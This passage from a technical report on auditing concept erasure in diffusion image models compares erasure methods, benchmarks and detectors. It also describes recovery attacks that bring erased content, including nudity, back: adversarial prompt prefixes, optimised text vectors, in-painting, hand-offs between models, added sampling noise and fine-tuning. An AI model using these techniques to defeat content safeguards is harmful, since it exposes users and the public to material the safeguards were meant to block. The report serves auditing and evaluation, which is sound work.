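3. Replace each marked vector with the vector from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same grid.

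Every replacement vector comes from the model's own calculation for that picture, so the next layer receives the kind of values it normally receives. The artefact rate for SAeUron's features fell from 57% to 16.3%, and the erasure was almost as complete as with steering. Without the second step, the erased object became unrecognisable in only 49% of images instead of 85%, because information about an object spreads into neighbouring positions.

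PER's effect varies between concepts, which Cassano and colleagues attribute to how well the features detect each one. For dogs, it lowered the artefact rate only from 56.9% to 52.9%. On SDXL Turbo, a faster model, neither steering nor PER made the object unrecognisable in more than about 14% of images.

The two papers report different results for resistance to hostile prompts. Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron's performance hardly drops under them. In Cassano and colleagues' test, which optimised a short prefix for each prompt, SAeUron's erasure rate fell from 83.7% to 34.2%, and to 28.3% with PER. On ordinary benchmarks, Cassano and colleagues also found more erasure and more collateral damage from SAeUron than the original paper reports, as a stronger multiplier would produce. The exact artefact rate may therefore depend on the settings, but the distorted activations are good reason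 to expect some damage whenever the multiplier is large.

The finding concerns steering, so it does not rule out other uses of the same features. Shi and colleagues, for instance, use sparse autoencoders to audit models that someone else has edited.

### Filters

Filters run before and after the diffusion model. A prompt filter can save compute by refusing a request before generation starts, but it has to predict from the text what the image will show. The prompt "A woman looking seductive", an example from Meng and colleagues, doesn't mention nudity but can still produce it. With Latent Guard, which checks the prompt's embedding for unwanted concepts, 37% of images in their tests still contained nudity.

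An output filter examines the finished picture, so the prompt's wording doesn't matter, but the filter's value depends on its detector's error rates. Adding it to another safeguard may also help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If Concept Corrector leaves cats in 4% of images and a filter catches nine cats in ten, the user should see a cat in 0.4% of images, but only if the filter catches the remaining cats as often as it catches cats in general. If Concept Corrector's detector and the filter's both miss hairless cats, most of the 4% may get through.

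### What the auditor has to examine

Users of a hosted service can send requests but can't change the code that answers them, so SLD, Concept Corrector, SAeUron and filters can all be reasonable choices. The auditor should examine the whole served system, with every layer switched on and configured as it will be for users. The verdict should list the SLD preset, the SAeUron multiplier, the timing of the checks and each detector's version, since changing any of them can change the result.

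The auditor also has to test every way users can reach the model. Concept Corrector left nudity in 4% of images from ordinary prompts, but an attack through in-painting, where the model fills in part of a picture the user supplies, succeeded 19.3% of the time. If the vision-language model times out, the service might withhold the image or send it unchecked, so the auditor should trigger a timeout to find out which happens. The auditor can then switch off one layer at a time to see how much the result depends on each.

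A user who downloads the model can remove all of these safeguards. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that SAeUron is practical only where users have no direct access to the model. The auditor should therefore test the weights in a standard sampler, without the developer's filters or other additions. If the developer relied entirely on run-time methods, this test is unnecessary because the weights are the same as the original model's.

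A company that runs a model on its own website and also publishes the weights needs a separate audit verdict for each, because a pass for the website is not evidence that the published weights would pass.

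## Measuring erasure from generated images

Most published evidence for erasure comes from counting pictures. The usual test has five steps:

1. Write two lists of prompts, one asking for the concept and one for things the model must still draw.
2. Fix the sampler, the number of steps and the guidance scale, and give each prompt a seed, the number that determines the starting noise.
3. Generate every picture twice, once with the original model and once with the edited one.
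4. Run a detector on the pictures from the first list. The share it flags is the target rate.
5. Score the pictures from the second list for retention.

Using the same seeds for both models makes small losses easier to measure. In the earlier fox example, with 1,000 pictures from each model, chance could move the measured difference by about 3 points either way. If the seeds match, and the fox disappears in 60 pairs and appears in 30, the measured drop is 3 points, with an uncertainty of just under 2 points either way.

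Three public benchmarks provide ready-made versions of the test. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) provides the collection of objects in different styles on which Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, or HUB (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), contains far more prompts for each concept than earlier tests. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) adds prompts that describe a concept without naming it.

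| Benchmark | Targets | Prompts that ask for the target | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas | 60 styles and 20 objects | Every style combined with every object | Separate retention scores for styles and objects |
| HUB | 33 celebrities, styles, characters and unsafe concepts | 16,000 per concept: 10,000 in English, 5,000 translated, 1,000 adversarial | Realistic prompts, other languages, related words |
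| EMMA | 206 concepts in five domains | Names, synonyms, short and long descriptions | Indirect prompts, look-alikes, social bias |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because similar names can refer to opposite measures. In UnlearnCanvas, "unlearning accuracy" is the share of pictures in which a classifier fails to recognise the target, while Deng and colleagues use "Unlearn Acc" for the share in which it succeeds, so lower scores are better. Results also differ with the setup. After Concept Ablation, a classifier failed to find the erased object in 47% of pictures in UnlearnCanvas but in only 17% in EMMA. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, try to make results comparable with a software library that runs twelve methods and nine measures through one pipeline and records all the settings. Its public ranking covers only the erasure of nudity.

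### Detectors and their errors

The choice of detector depends on the concept. ResNet-50, a common object classifier, assigns a picture to one of 1,000 categories, while ML-Decoder can report several objects in the same picture. NudeNet marks exposed body parts, and a detector from GIPHY recognises about 2,300 celebrities. For styles and cartoon characters, researchers often train their own classifier or ask a vision-language model.

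A detector's accuracy on real pictures doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on generated ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings. It named the right style for 85.4% of paintings it hadn't seen, but for only 56.7% of pictures from a diffusion model trained on the same collection. Accuracy on generated pictures was 98% with their own 60 styles. Those styles come from an online photo editor that applies each one very consistently, so a classifier for real painters' styles will probably do worse.

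Pictures from edited models are harder still. Wei and colleagues labelled pictures by hand after erasing bicycles, backpacks, cats and fire hydrants with three methods, using 50 pictures for each concept and method, and checked three detectors against the labels:

| Detector | Accuracy on the original model's pictures | Average accuracy on edited models' pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 97.0% | 67.8% |
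| CLIP with a fixed threshold | 96.5% | 50.7% |
| ShareGPT4V, a vision-language model that writes captions | 100% | 36.8% |

One likely reason is that edited models draw more half-formed and ambiguous objects. EMMA uses ML-Decoder, the best of the three, for its object results, but even this detector was wrong about roughly a third of the edited pictures in this check. Its accuracy was similar for MACE, UCE and ESD, so comparisons between them are somewhat safer than the individual percentages. But the accuracy figures don't separate misses from false alarms, so readers can't use them to correct a reported rate.

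HUB uses a vision-language model to detect styles and characters. It gives the model three example pictures from the diffusion model before erasure, then has it reason step by step about the test picture. One such detector was right for 83.2% of characters and 82.5% of styles, and another for 85.1% and 76.1%, but these checks used existing collections of Disney characters and artworks, not the output of edited models. After the most thorough erasure method in HUB, the detector found the character in only 2.6% of pictures, so false alarms must have been rare there. If the detector is wrong about as often on these pictures as on the existing collections, most of its errors are misses, and the character appears in more than 2.6% of them.

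#### What counts as a detection

An auditor should break NudeNet totals down by body part. Deng and colleagues counted 694 detections for the unedited SDXL on the 4,703 I2P prompts, which earlier tests also used. Of these detections, 428 were armpits, bellies or feet, which would also be visible in a picture of a swimmer. A method could therefore reduce the total a great deal by putting people in long sleeves. The auditor should also report how many pictures contained any of the parts that the specification forbids.

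Classifiers that must choose from a fixed list of labels cause a different error. After ESD erased an object in UnlearnCanvas, the pictures often had no clear subject and looked vaguely like waves or foliage. The classifier had no category for unrecognisable images, so it labelled many of them "Sea" or "Trees", which counted as successful erasure when the target was dogs or horses. ESD scored relatively badly when the target was the sea, perhaps because its usual blurry replacement looks like the sea.

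A detector can also react to part of a concept. When Shi and colleagues tried to restore erased concepts by changing activations, some of the pictures their detectors flagged contained only an associated texture or body part. A patch of tabby fur on a sofa isn't a cat, but if the erased concept is a style, a texture may be most of what the specification covers. A person should sort the flagged pictures into whole objects, fragments and false alarms, using the reference images from the specification.

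### CLIP and FID

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for pictures, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. Researchers look for a high score between everyday pictures and their captions, and a low score between the edited model's pictures and the name of the erased concept.

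Useful scores fall within a narrow range. Good models score about 31 on everyday captions, and Wei and colleagues set the threshold for detecting an object at the equivalent of 26.5. The average can also be low even when a few pictures clearly show the concept.

CLIP and a classifier can rank the same erasure methods differently. Lu and colleagues applied both to pictures generated from prompts naming the erased concept. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised the concept in only 0.6% of pictures, the second-best result of seven methods, but the average CLIP score was 24.3, the worst. ESD-x did better on CLIP, at 21.1, but worse with the classifier, at 3.6%. Gradient ascent often replaces the concept with one consistent substitute. If that substitute is closely related to the target, it would still raise the CLIP score, but a classifier would not count it as the target. CLIP is therefore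 better suited to measuring how well pictures match their prompts than to deciding whether a concept is present.

FID measures the difference between two collections of pictures. An image-recognition network turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, and the calculation summarises each collection by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

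If each picture were described by only one number, the FID between two collections would be the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Two collections with means of 5.0 and 5.3 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 would have an FID of $0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$.

Comparing an erased model's pictures with the original model's is more useful for measuring retention than comparing them with real photographs, because it measures change, whether or not the new pictures look realistic. In HUB, the original model's pictures of everyday captions have an FID of 13.20 from real photographs and MACE's have 13.31, so MACE appears to have changed very little, while ESD looks worse at 14.17. Measured against the original model's pictures, however, MACE scores 4.56, slightly more than ESD's 4.48.

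FID can even improve because a concept has been erased. EMMA compares pictures from its own test prompts with everyday photographs. For celebrities, FID improves from 130 for the original model to 84 for ESD. This may be because ESD draws ordinary scenes in place of portraits, and these look more like everyday photographs. FID is also insensitive to small losses. If foxes appear in 20 of 30,000 pictures, removing every fox barely changes the mean or covariance that FID compares.

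### How much a clean result can support

Suppose an auditor generates 100 independent pictures and none shows the concept. The calculation from the specification gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

A model with a true rate of about 3% would pass this test one time in twenty. On a website that receives 10,000 requests for the concept a day, such a model would produce about 300 pictures of it daily. The upper limit rises to 4.7% with one detection in 100 images and to 6.2% with two.

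These limits assume that every picture is an independent trial. With $m$ pictures from each prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between pictures from the same prompt, $n$ pictures carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten pictures from each of ten prompts and $\rho = 0.2$, that is about 36 pictures, and the limit rises from 3% to 8%. If all the pictures from one prompt either show the concept or don't, the test has only ten trials and the limit is 26%. EMMA generates 30 pictures per prompt and has five long descriptions for each concept. That gives stable averages over 79 objects but a weak basis for a verdict on any one of them.

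Detector errors change the estimate as well. If the detector catches a share $s$ of the pictures that show the concept and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the observed rate $r$ corresponds to a true rate of

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

With $r = 6\%$, $s = 85\%$ and $f = 4\%$, the true rate is about 2.5%. If the detector catches only half of the real cases ($s = 50\%$), the true rate is about 4.3%.

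Measuring $s$ on an edited model is hard because so few pictures show the concept. An auditor can instead check every flagged picture by hand, along with a random sample of the rest. If none of 200 sampled unflagged pictures shows the concept, at most about 1.5% of all unflagged pictures do, at 95% confidence.

### Zeros from a broken model

A model that produces nothing but coloured noise has a target rate of zero. Deng and colleagues came close to this case when they erased multiple object classes from SDXL. They measured the target rate with ResNet-50, and CLIP and FID on 30,000 everyday captions:

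| Model | Target recognised | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 87.2% | 31.6 | 11.9 |
| ESD | 77.8% | 31.5 | 13.9 |
| MACE | 64.3% | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 30.6 | 14.9 |
| UCE | 0% | 22.3 | 37.4 |
| RECE | 0% | 22.2 | 35.7 |

UCE and RECE have the best target rates because their image generation had collapsed. As the other columns show, neither model could still generate proper images from ordinary captions. The failure is specific to this task and setup. When the same team used UCE to erase artists' styles from SDXL, its CLIP score was 31.4 and its FID 14.1. UCE had also kept other objects intact when Gandikota and colleagues erased single classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

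Partial damage is easier to overlook. In HUB, MACE cut the rate of unsafe content from 65% to 34%, but the model's average ImageReward score on everyday captions also fell, from 0.17 to −1.40. ImageReward is a measure, based on human preferences, of how well pictures match their prompts. Some of the drop in unsafe content may therefore have occurred because the model no longer follows prompts well.

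Everyday captions won't reveal a model that fails only when a prompt names the erased concept. HUB's selective alignment test checks for this failure. If the erased concept is Pikachu and the prompt is "Pikachu on a skateboard beside a lake", a language model lists the other items, and a vision-language model checks whether the skateboard and the lake are in the picture. Across celebrities, styles and characters, the original model included 56% of the other items, Concept Ablation 60%, and Receler, a method that adds small erasing modules, 50%. An edited model can score higher than the original, possibly because it has one fewer item to draw.

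### Prompts that avoid the name

The target rate also depends on how the prompts ask. EMMA's long description of a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". To check that the descriptions were clear enough, Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to choose the concept from five options, and they were right for 93% of the long descriptions. (Choosing from a list is easier than naming the thing unaided.) The next table turns EMMA's erasure scores for objects into the share of pictures in which ML-Decoder found the target:

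| Prompt | Original model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 10.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| Synonym or nickname | 59.1% | 17.9% | 19.9% | 9.5% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 32.4% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 29.5% |

MACE is clearly the best when the prompt names the object, but UCE is slightly better when the prompt describes it. If a specification required tests only with names, a model would pass even if it still generated the object for more than a quarter of the long descriptions.

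EMMA's short descriptions of celebrities are too weak to test erasure. The detector found the right person in only 4% of the original model's pictures, so the edited models' very low rates provide almost no evidence of erasure.

I2P has a similar weakness. Moon and colleagues report, citing its creators, that only 2.8% of the images generated from its prompts had a NudeNet probability above 50%. The original model produced unsafe content in 65% of images with Moon and colleagues' own prompts, compared with 34% with I2P. After UCE, the rates were 60% and 36%, so UCE did little to suppress unsafe content with either set of prompts.

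Translating prompts can also expose incomplete erasure. HUB's translated prompts are in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. After Concept Ablation, the target celebrity appeared in 2.2% of pictures from English prompts and 12.8% of those from translated prompts.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

UnlearnCanvas separates two kinds of retention. When the target is a style, in-domain retention is how often a classifier still recognises the other styles, and cross-domain retention is how often it recognises the objects. ESD and UCE both erased styles in about 98% of pictures, so the difference between them shows only in retention. After ESD, the classifier recognised other styles 81% of the time and objects 94% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% after UCE.

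Erasing narrow targets caused more damage. Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on erasing combinations such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh while keeping other dogs and other Van Goghs. ESD erased the combination in 91% of pictures. But for this kind of request it in effect erased both the style and the object, since the classifier then recognised the style in only 5% of pictures of other objects, and the object in only 15% of pictures in other styles.

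When six styles were erased one after another, styles from earlier requests began to return as later edits changed the model, and UCE's average retention fell from 81% to 29% after the second request. An auditor should therefore retest old targets whenever someone erases a new one.

EMMA compares how well models draw random objects and objects that look like the erased target, such as motorcycles when the target is bicycles. The original model drew both kinds recognisably in about 94% of pictures. After erasure with MACE, the figure was 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for look-alikes. After ESD, it was 87.8% for random objects and 74.6% for look-alikes. This supports the objection by Li and colleagues that everyday captions mostly test things unrelated to the target.

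Erasure can also damage concepts that an auditor might not think to list. HUB selects candidates automatically by taking the 100 words in a dictionary database that are closest to the target according to CLIP. For Pikachu, these include "banana" and "lemon", presumably because they are yellow. The original model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten pictures. After Pikachu was erased, the model drew one in two of ten pictures with ESD and six of ten with UCE. With MACE, it drew bananas in the wrong colour. With only ten pictures per word, the drop from eight to six could easily be chance, but the drop to two probably isn't. The automatic lists help find concepts that may be damaged, which the auditor can then test with several hundred pictures each.

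Erasure may also change how the model draws people when the prompt doesn't specify a gender or ethnicity. EMMA uses CLIP similarity to measure how much closer pictures of "a person" are to pictures of "a man" than to pictures of "a woman". The gap was 0.005 for the original model and 0.014 after ESD erased objects. Wei and colleagues write that ESD also increased ethnic bias, but in their main results, which use CLIP, the ethnic gaps after ESD are the same as the original model's or smaller. All these differences are tiny, and it is unclear whether a user would notice them.

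HUB's overall ranking shows why a single score is a bad basis for choosing a method. UCE has the best average rank of seven methods because it preserves image quality and other concepts well, but it ranks sixth at keeping the target concept out of images. If a specification set separate pass marks for erasure and retention, UCE would fail for some targets despite its average rank.

### Turning the counts into a verdict

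Shi and colleagues require each comparison to pass three checks before they examine the network. The original model must show the target when the prompt names it, the original model must not show the target when the prompt names a substitute, such as "dog" for "cat", and the edited model must not show the target even when the prompt names it. If only the last check fails, they call the result a direct erasure failure. That result needs no recovery test, because an ordinary prompt has already produced the concept.

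They set a separate detector threshold for each check. For the original model's cat pictures, the threshold is normally set to catch as many as possible while keeping at least 95% of the flags correct. For its dog pictures, the threshold is the score that 90% of them stay below. The edited model's threshold is halfway between the two. If the first two were 0.8 and 0.2, the edited model's would be 0.5, so an edited picture with a cat score of 0.45 would count as suppressed even though it scored higher than at least 90% of the dog pictures. The auditor should keep the raw scores so that others can see how many passes were close.

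Direct failures can be common, as with ESD and MACE on SDXL. A pass is evidence of suppression only for the prompts, seeds and settings tested, and the sample size limits how strong that evidence is. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, the classifier recognised the target in less than 5% of images from ordinary prompts for every method, but the methods differed greatly when the team changed other inputs.

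## Testing whether an erased concept can return

A recovery test changes something other than the ordinary prompt and checks whether the erased concept reappears. If the concept returns, the edited network may still be able to draw it, or the test may have supplied what the network lacked. Filling in a missing ear in a photograph of a cat, for example, doesn't show that a model can draw cats. The tester therefore has to consider how much of the concept the test supplied, as well as how often the concept returned.

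Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They used seven methods to erase ten objects (such as churches, golf balls and English springer spaniels) and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested every edited model with several kinds of recovery test. Their percentages come from an object classifier, so they cover only the ten objects.

### What avoidance and destruction predict

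Lu and colleagues propose two mechanisms of erasure, avoidance and destruction, which should behave differently in these tests. An edit that works by avoidance only redirects the guidance, so any test that reaches the concept another way should bring it back.

An edit that works by destruction makes images of the concept unlikely but doesn't change the direction in which a prompt guides generation. The model then generates the closest image that is still likely. Few methods should therefore recover the concept, the replacement should be fairly consistent, and similar concepts should be degraded more than by an edit that only redirects the guidance.

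To check the replacements, the team applied edits of increasing strength and measured how far the average CLIP vector of 25 pictures moved from its original position. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in line with the strength, and the pictures converged on one substitute. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the distance grew more slowly at high strengths, and the pictures stayed as varied as pictures made without a prompt. This check gives the model no information about the concept, but it requires several versions of the edit, which an outside auditor rarely has. Avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. For example, Concept Ablation is designed to map every request for Grumpy Cat to the same anchor.

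### Searching for another text input

Textual inversion is a technique for teaching a model a user's own subject, such as a particular toy. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts one text vector until the model, given that vector, accurately predicts the noise added to a set of example pictures. In a recovery test, the examples show the erased concept.

The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the erased object. The last column instead gives the share of pictures from ordinary prompts in which it recognised other objects. The columns on finishing a picture and on added noise report tests described below.

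| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised text vector | Finishing a picture after 5 steps | Finishing a picture after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
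| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The optimised vector raises UCE's rate from 4.4% to 71.2%, but STEREO's only from 0.0% to 6.3%. This is unsurprising, because STEREO's training already includes a search for such vectors. UCE's result fits the earlier two-number example, in which another vector still produced the old output for "cat". RECE is meant to prevent this, but the test still found a vector that brought the concept back in 58.2% of pictures.

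Lu and colleagues also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts. It succeeded in only 7.2% of pictures against RECE and 6.5% against gradient ascent. An auditor who ran only that search would have judged the two methods about equally thorough.

The optimised vector carries some information about the concept, because the test fits it to 100 example pictures. It holds only 768 numbers, while a single latent in Stable Diffusion holds 16,384, so it can't store the pictures. If the model uses the vector to produce churches in new settings and from new angles, most of the detail must come from the network.

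If textual inversion finds an input vector that makes the edited model draw the erased concept, that doesn't by itself prove that the concept survived the edit. The network may be assembling it from other concepts it can still draw. For example, a model that has lost English springer spaniels but still draws other spaniels could probably produce a springer from a well-chosen vector. Textual inversion also works for toys that were not in any model's training data.

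A prompt can also bring back an erased concept without any optimisation if it mentions things that usually accompany the concept. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) defines a score for this kind of recovery. To test for the umbrella in the specification above, a tester could prompt for commuters in a downpour and check whether umbrellas appear.

### Covering part of a picture

In-painting tests give the edited model visual context instead of a text vector. Lu and colleagues took 512 by 512 pixel pictures of each concept, covered a central square of 225 by 225 pixels, and had the model fill it in. The other 81% of each picture remained visible.

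The classifier scored the whole image, including the part that the test had supplied. It recognised the object in 77.7% of images from the original model and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those from the edited models. The edited models' scores are so close that they hardly distinguish the erasure methods. An image of a church with a plain grey square in the middle might also score well, because the classifier may still recognise the church from the surrounding area.

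CLIP scores for the covered area alone range from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, with 29.5 for the original model. ESD-u (23.9) does better than gradient ascent (24.8) here, the reverse of their order in the other tests. The task-vector model, which resisted the optimised vector well, filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*. This may show that the model retained the painting, or that it could continue the brushstrokes around the covered area, which any model with working self-attention should be able to do to some degree.

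### Finishing what the original model began

In this test, the original model starts drawing the concept and the edited model takes over after a few steps. Lu and colleagues switched after 5 or 10 of 50 steps.

The half-finished picture looks like noise. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the image content has a weight of only about 0.13 after 5 steps and 0.2 after 10, while the noise still has a weight close to 1. But averaging over many neighbouring positions cancels much of the noise, so the network can detect large shapes long before any detail exists. The test therefore gives the edited model a rough layout, which the model has to turn into a recognisable object.

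STEREO's rate rises from 3.2% after 5 steps to 21.2% after 10, more than three times the rate with the optimised vector. Its resistance to hostile text did not extend to partly generated images. The same partly generated images produced the object in 62.1% of runs with UCE but only 3.2% with gradient ascent, so the layout alone isn't enough to produce a recognisable object.

#### The audit of Sharma and colleagues

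Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, built an earlier audit on this kind of test. The original model runs a share $\psi$ of the steps and the edited model runs the rest, both with the same prompt. They used 100 steps and eight values of $\psi$, from 0.001 (in practice, no steps) to 0.55.

Two scores summarise the resulting pictures $p_1,\dots,p_N$. For an erased concept, they amount to

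$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{original}\mid p_i),\qquad \text{CRS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\big(\cos(f(p_i),f(u_i))\big)$$

The Concept Confidence Score (CCS) uses a classifier trained to tell the original model's pictures from the edited model's. It is the average probability with which the classifier labels a picture as the original model's, so a low score is good. The Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) compares the features $f(p_i)$ of each picture with the features $f(u_i)$ of a picture that the edited model made alone. A high score is good because it means that starting the picture with the original model made little difference.

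The paper is inconsistent about CCS. Its December 2024 revision prints the formula with $1-P$ in place of $P$, but its results tables mark low values as better. The formula above uses $P$, which agrees with the tables and with Deng and colleagues, who describe CCS as confidence that the output belongs to the original model's domain.

The formula for CRS can't give a score above 0.5, because the cosine is at most 1 and the arctangent of 1 is $\pi/4$. Deng and colleagues nevertheless report a CRS of 0.82 for their own method, AVCE, so they must calculate it differently. CRS scores are therefore reliably comparable only within one paper.

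After Concept Ablation erased R2D2, the *Star Wars* robot, the CCS was 0.98 or 0.99 with all three classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tried. For Grumpy Cat, it was between 0.34 and 0.39. Some scores depend heavily on the network that computes them. After ESD erased Van Gogh's *The Bedroom in Arles*, the CRS was 0.03 with one network, 0.12 with another and 0.37 with a third.

CCS also doesn't measure the concept directly. If an edited model produces slightly blurred pictures, the classifier may learn to separate sharp pictures from blurred ones, and a sharp picture without R2D2 would then count as a return of the concept.

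Sharma and colleagues offer a proof that some value of $\psi$ brings the concept back with high probability. This is true of any edited model, even one that has lost the concept completely, because as $\psi$ approaches 1 the original model draws nearly the whole picture. The smallest $\psi$ that brings the concept back is more informative. In one of their examples with ESD-u, a $\psi$ of 0.089 was enough, which means the original model did about 9 of the 100 steps. A curve of return rate against $\psi$ would be more useful than an average that includes runs in which the original model did 55 steps.

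Deng and colleagues applied the audit to SDXL to show that erasure methods that resist hostile prompts still leave the concept in the model. For object erasure, STEREO had a CRS of 0.20 and a CCS of 0.62, while AVCE had a CRS of 0.82 and a CCS of 0.18. But a classifier had recognised the target in 72% of the pictures STEREO's model generated from ordinary prompts, so STEREO's scores can't show that the concept was hidden. AVCE also has an advantage in this comparison because its training uses signals from auditing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one auditing protocol.

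### Adding noise along the way

The common deterministic sampler always makes the same picture from the same prompt and starting noise. Lu and colleagues changed it to add fresh random noise after every step, in larger amounts than usual. If an edit only steers the model away from churches, the added noise may push the half-finished picture back to a state from which the network would complete a church.

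The noise contains nothing about churches, but the selection of pictures does. For each prompt, the team generated 24 pictures with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. A model that draws a church in 1% of independent pictures will produce at least one among 24 with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 0.21$$

That is close to UCE's 21.9%. To measure the effect of the added noise, the tester should also make 24 pictures with ordinary sampling and different seeds, then choose among them in the same way.

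Lu and colleagues report a more worrying result in their appendix. With two standard samplers that add only the usual amount of noise, the classifier recognised the target in 13% to 21% of pictures for ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE, compared with close to 0% for the deterministic sampler. They don't give the number of attempts behind those rates, so selection may explain part of the difference. Still, users routinely change samplers, so a claim of suppression should cover the common ones.

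The noise test sometimes recovered an erased concept when the text tests could not. It brought back churches in models edited with gradient ascent and with STEREO, using the same prompt and seed as both unsuccessful text searches. On models edited with task vectors, it was also more successful than the optimised vector (11.0% compared with 6.2%).

The paper sketches a proof that adding noise gives the concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that some trace of the concept survived the edit, so it can't be used as evidence that a trace survived.

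### Resistance and general damage

The methods that resisted recovery best also did the most harm to the model's pictures of unrelated objects. The classifier recognised about 78% of these objects in the original model's pictures and 75.0% after UCE, but only 52.8% after STEREO, about the same as after gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues suggest that aggressively changing which images the model is likely to produce also distorts related concepts.

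The low recovery rates are hard to interpret because a model that draws most things badly will also draw the erased concept badly. A crude correction is to divide each recovery rate by the rate at which the edited model successfully draws unrelated objects. In the test with 10 steps from the original model, this raises UCE's rate from 62.1% to 83%, STEREO's from 21.2% to 40%, and gradient ascent's from 3.2% to 6%. STEREO looks less thorough after the correction, but gradient ascent still looks thorough, so general damage probably doesn't explain all of its resistance to recovery.

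The evidence for destruction is strongest for the method with the worst retention. Lu and colleagues don't strictly separate the two mechanisms, because task vectors and STEREO passed some tests and failed others.

### Return after further training

The tests so far leave the edited weights unchanged. Liu and Zhang (*Erased or Dormant?*, 2025) fine-tune the edited model lightly and check whether the concept returns. In their view, if a small change to the weights can restore a concept, the edit never truly removed it. They don't define "small", and this report's definition of removal excludes further training.

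Liu and Zhang tested UCE and ESD in two ways. The first used DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a subject and ties them to a rare made-up word. The second reversed ESD by training the model to move its prediction for "church" further in the direction that the word indicates, starting from a related prompt such as "building". They report that erased concepts often reappeared in convincing detail after very little training.

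DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on pictures of the concept, and people normally use it to teach models subjects that weren't in their training data. If it brings back an erased concept, the concept may have survived the edit, or the model may have learned it again from the pictures. The speed of learning might distinguish the two. If an edited model needs 40 updates to draw churches but 400 to learn an unfamiliar building of similar complexity, the edit probably left much of the model's information about churches intact.

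The reversed version of ESD uses no pictures of churches, but what it supplies depends on which model indicates the direction. If the original model does, it is teaching the concept again. If the edited model does, the test can only amplify what the edit left behind. In the earlier Van Gogh example, a fully successful ESD edit turned the name's effect from +0.3 into −0.3, and amplifying that would push the picture even further from Van Gogh. A return would then be good evidence that the edit had fallen short of its target. (Liu and Zhang's formula writes these predictions with $\theta$ and the erased model with $\theta'$, which points to the original model, though their notation varies.)

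#### Accidental returns

An erased concept can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues call this "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). They found that common, harmless fine-tuning could bring back an erased concept, and that developers currently have no way to guarantee that it won't. *The Illusion of Unlearning* also reports that erased concepts return after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts.

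The two-number example of UCE shows how this could happen. Changing the weights from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$ erased "cat" but also cut the output for "fox" from 2.2 to 0.6. Suppose a hobbyist then fine-tunes the model on pictures of foxes and sofas until their outputs are back at 2.2 and 1. Only the weights $(2, 1)$ give both outputs, so the output for "cat" also returns to 2, even though none of those pictures contained a cat.

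A real network has many more weights and could regain its ability to generate foxes without regaining cats. But nothing in the hobbyist's training discourages cats, and undoing part of the edit may be the easiest way to improve the foxes. The risk of an erased concept returning should be greater when the erasure has damaged related concepts, because people will want to repair them.

Resurgence is better evidence about the edited network than DreamBooth is, as long as the new training pictures don't contain the erased concept. If that concept is umbrellas, photographs of rainy streets would teach it to the model again, so the auditor should run the detector on the training set first. For a model with public weights, an audit could include a few typical fine-tuning runs, such as one on a drawing style and one on landscapes, and repeat the ordinary tests after each.

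### Video models

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) extends textual inversion to video generation models. It tests Wan2.2 and two sizes of CogVideoX, with objects, celebrities and nudity as targets. The method keeps all weights fixed and fits one text vector to reference clips from the original model. It then compares three rates: the original model's, the edited model's with a direct prompt, and the edited model's with the fitted vector.

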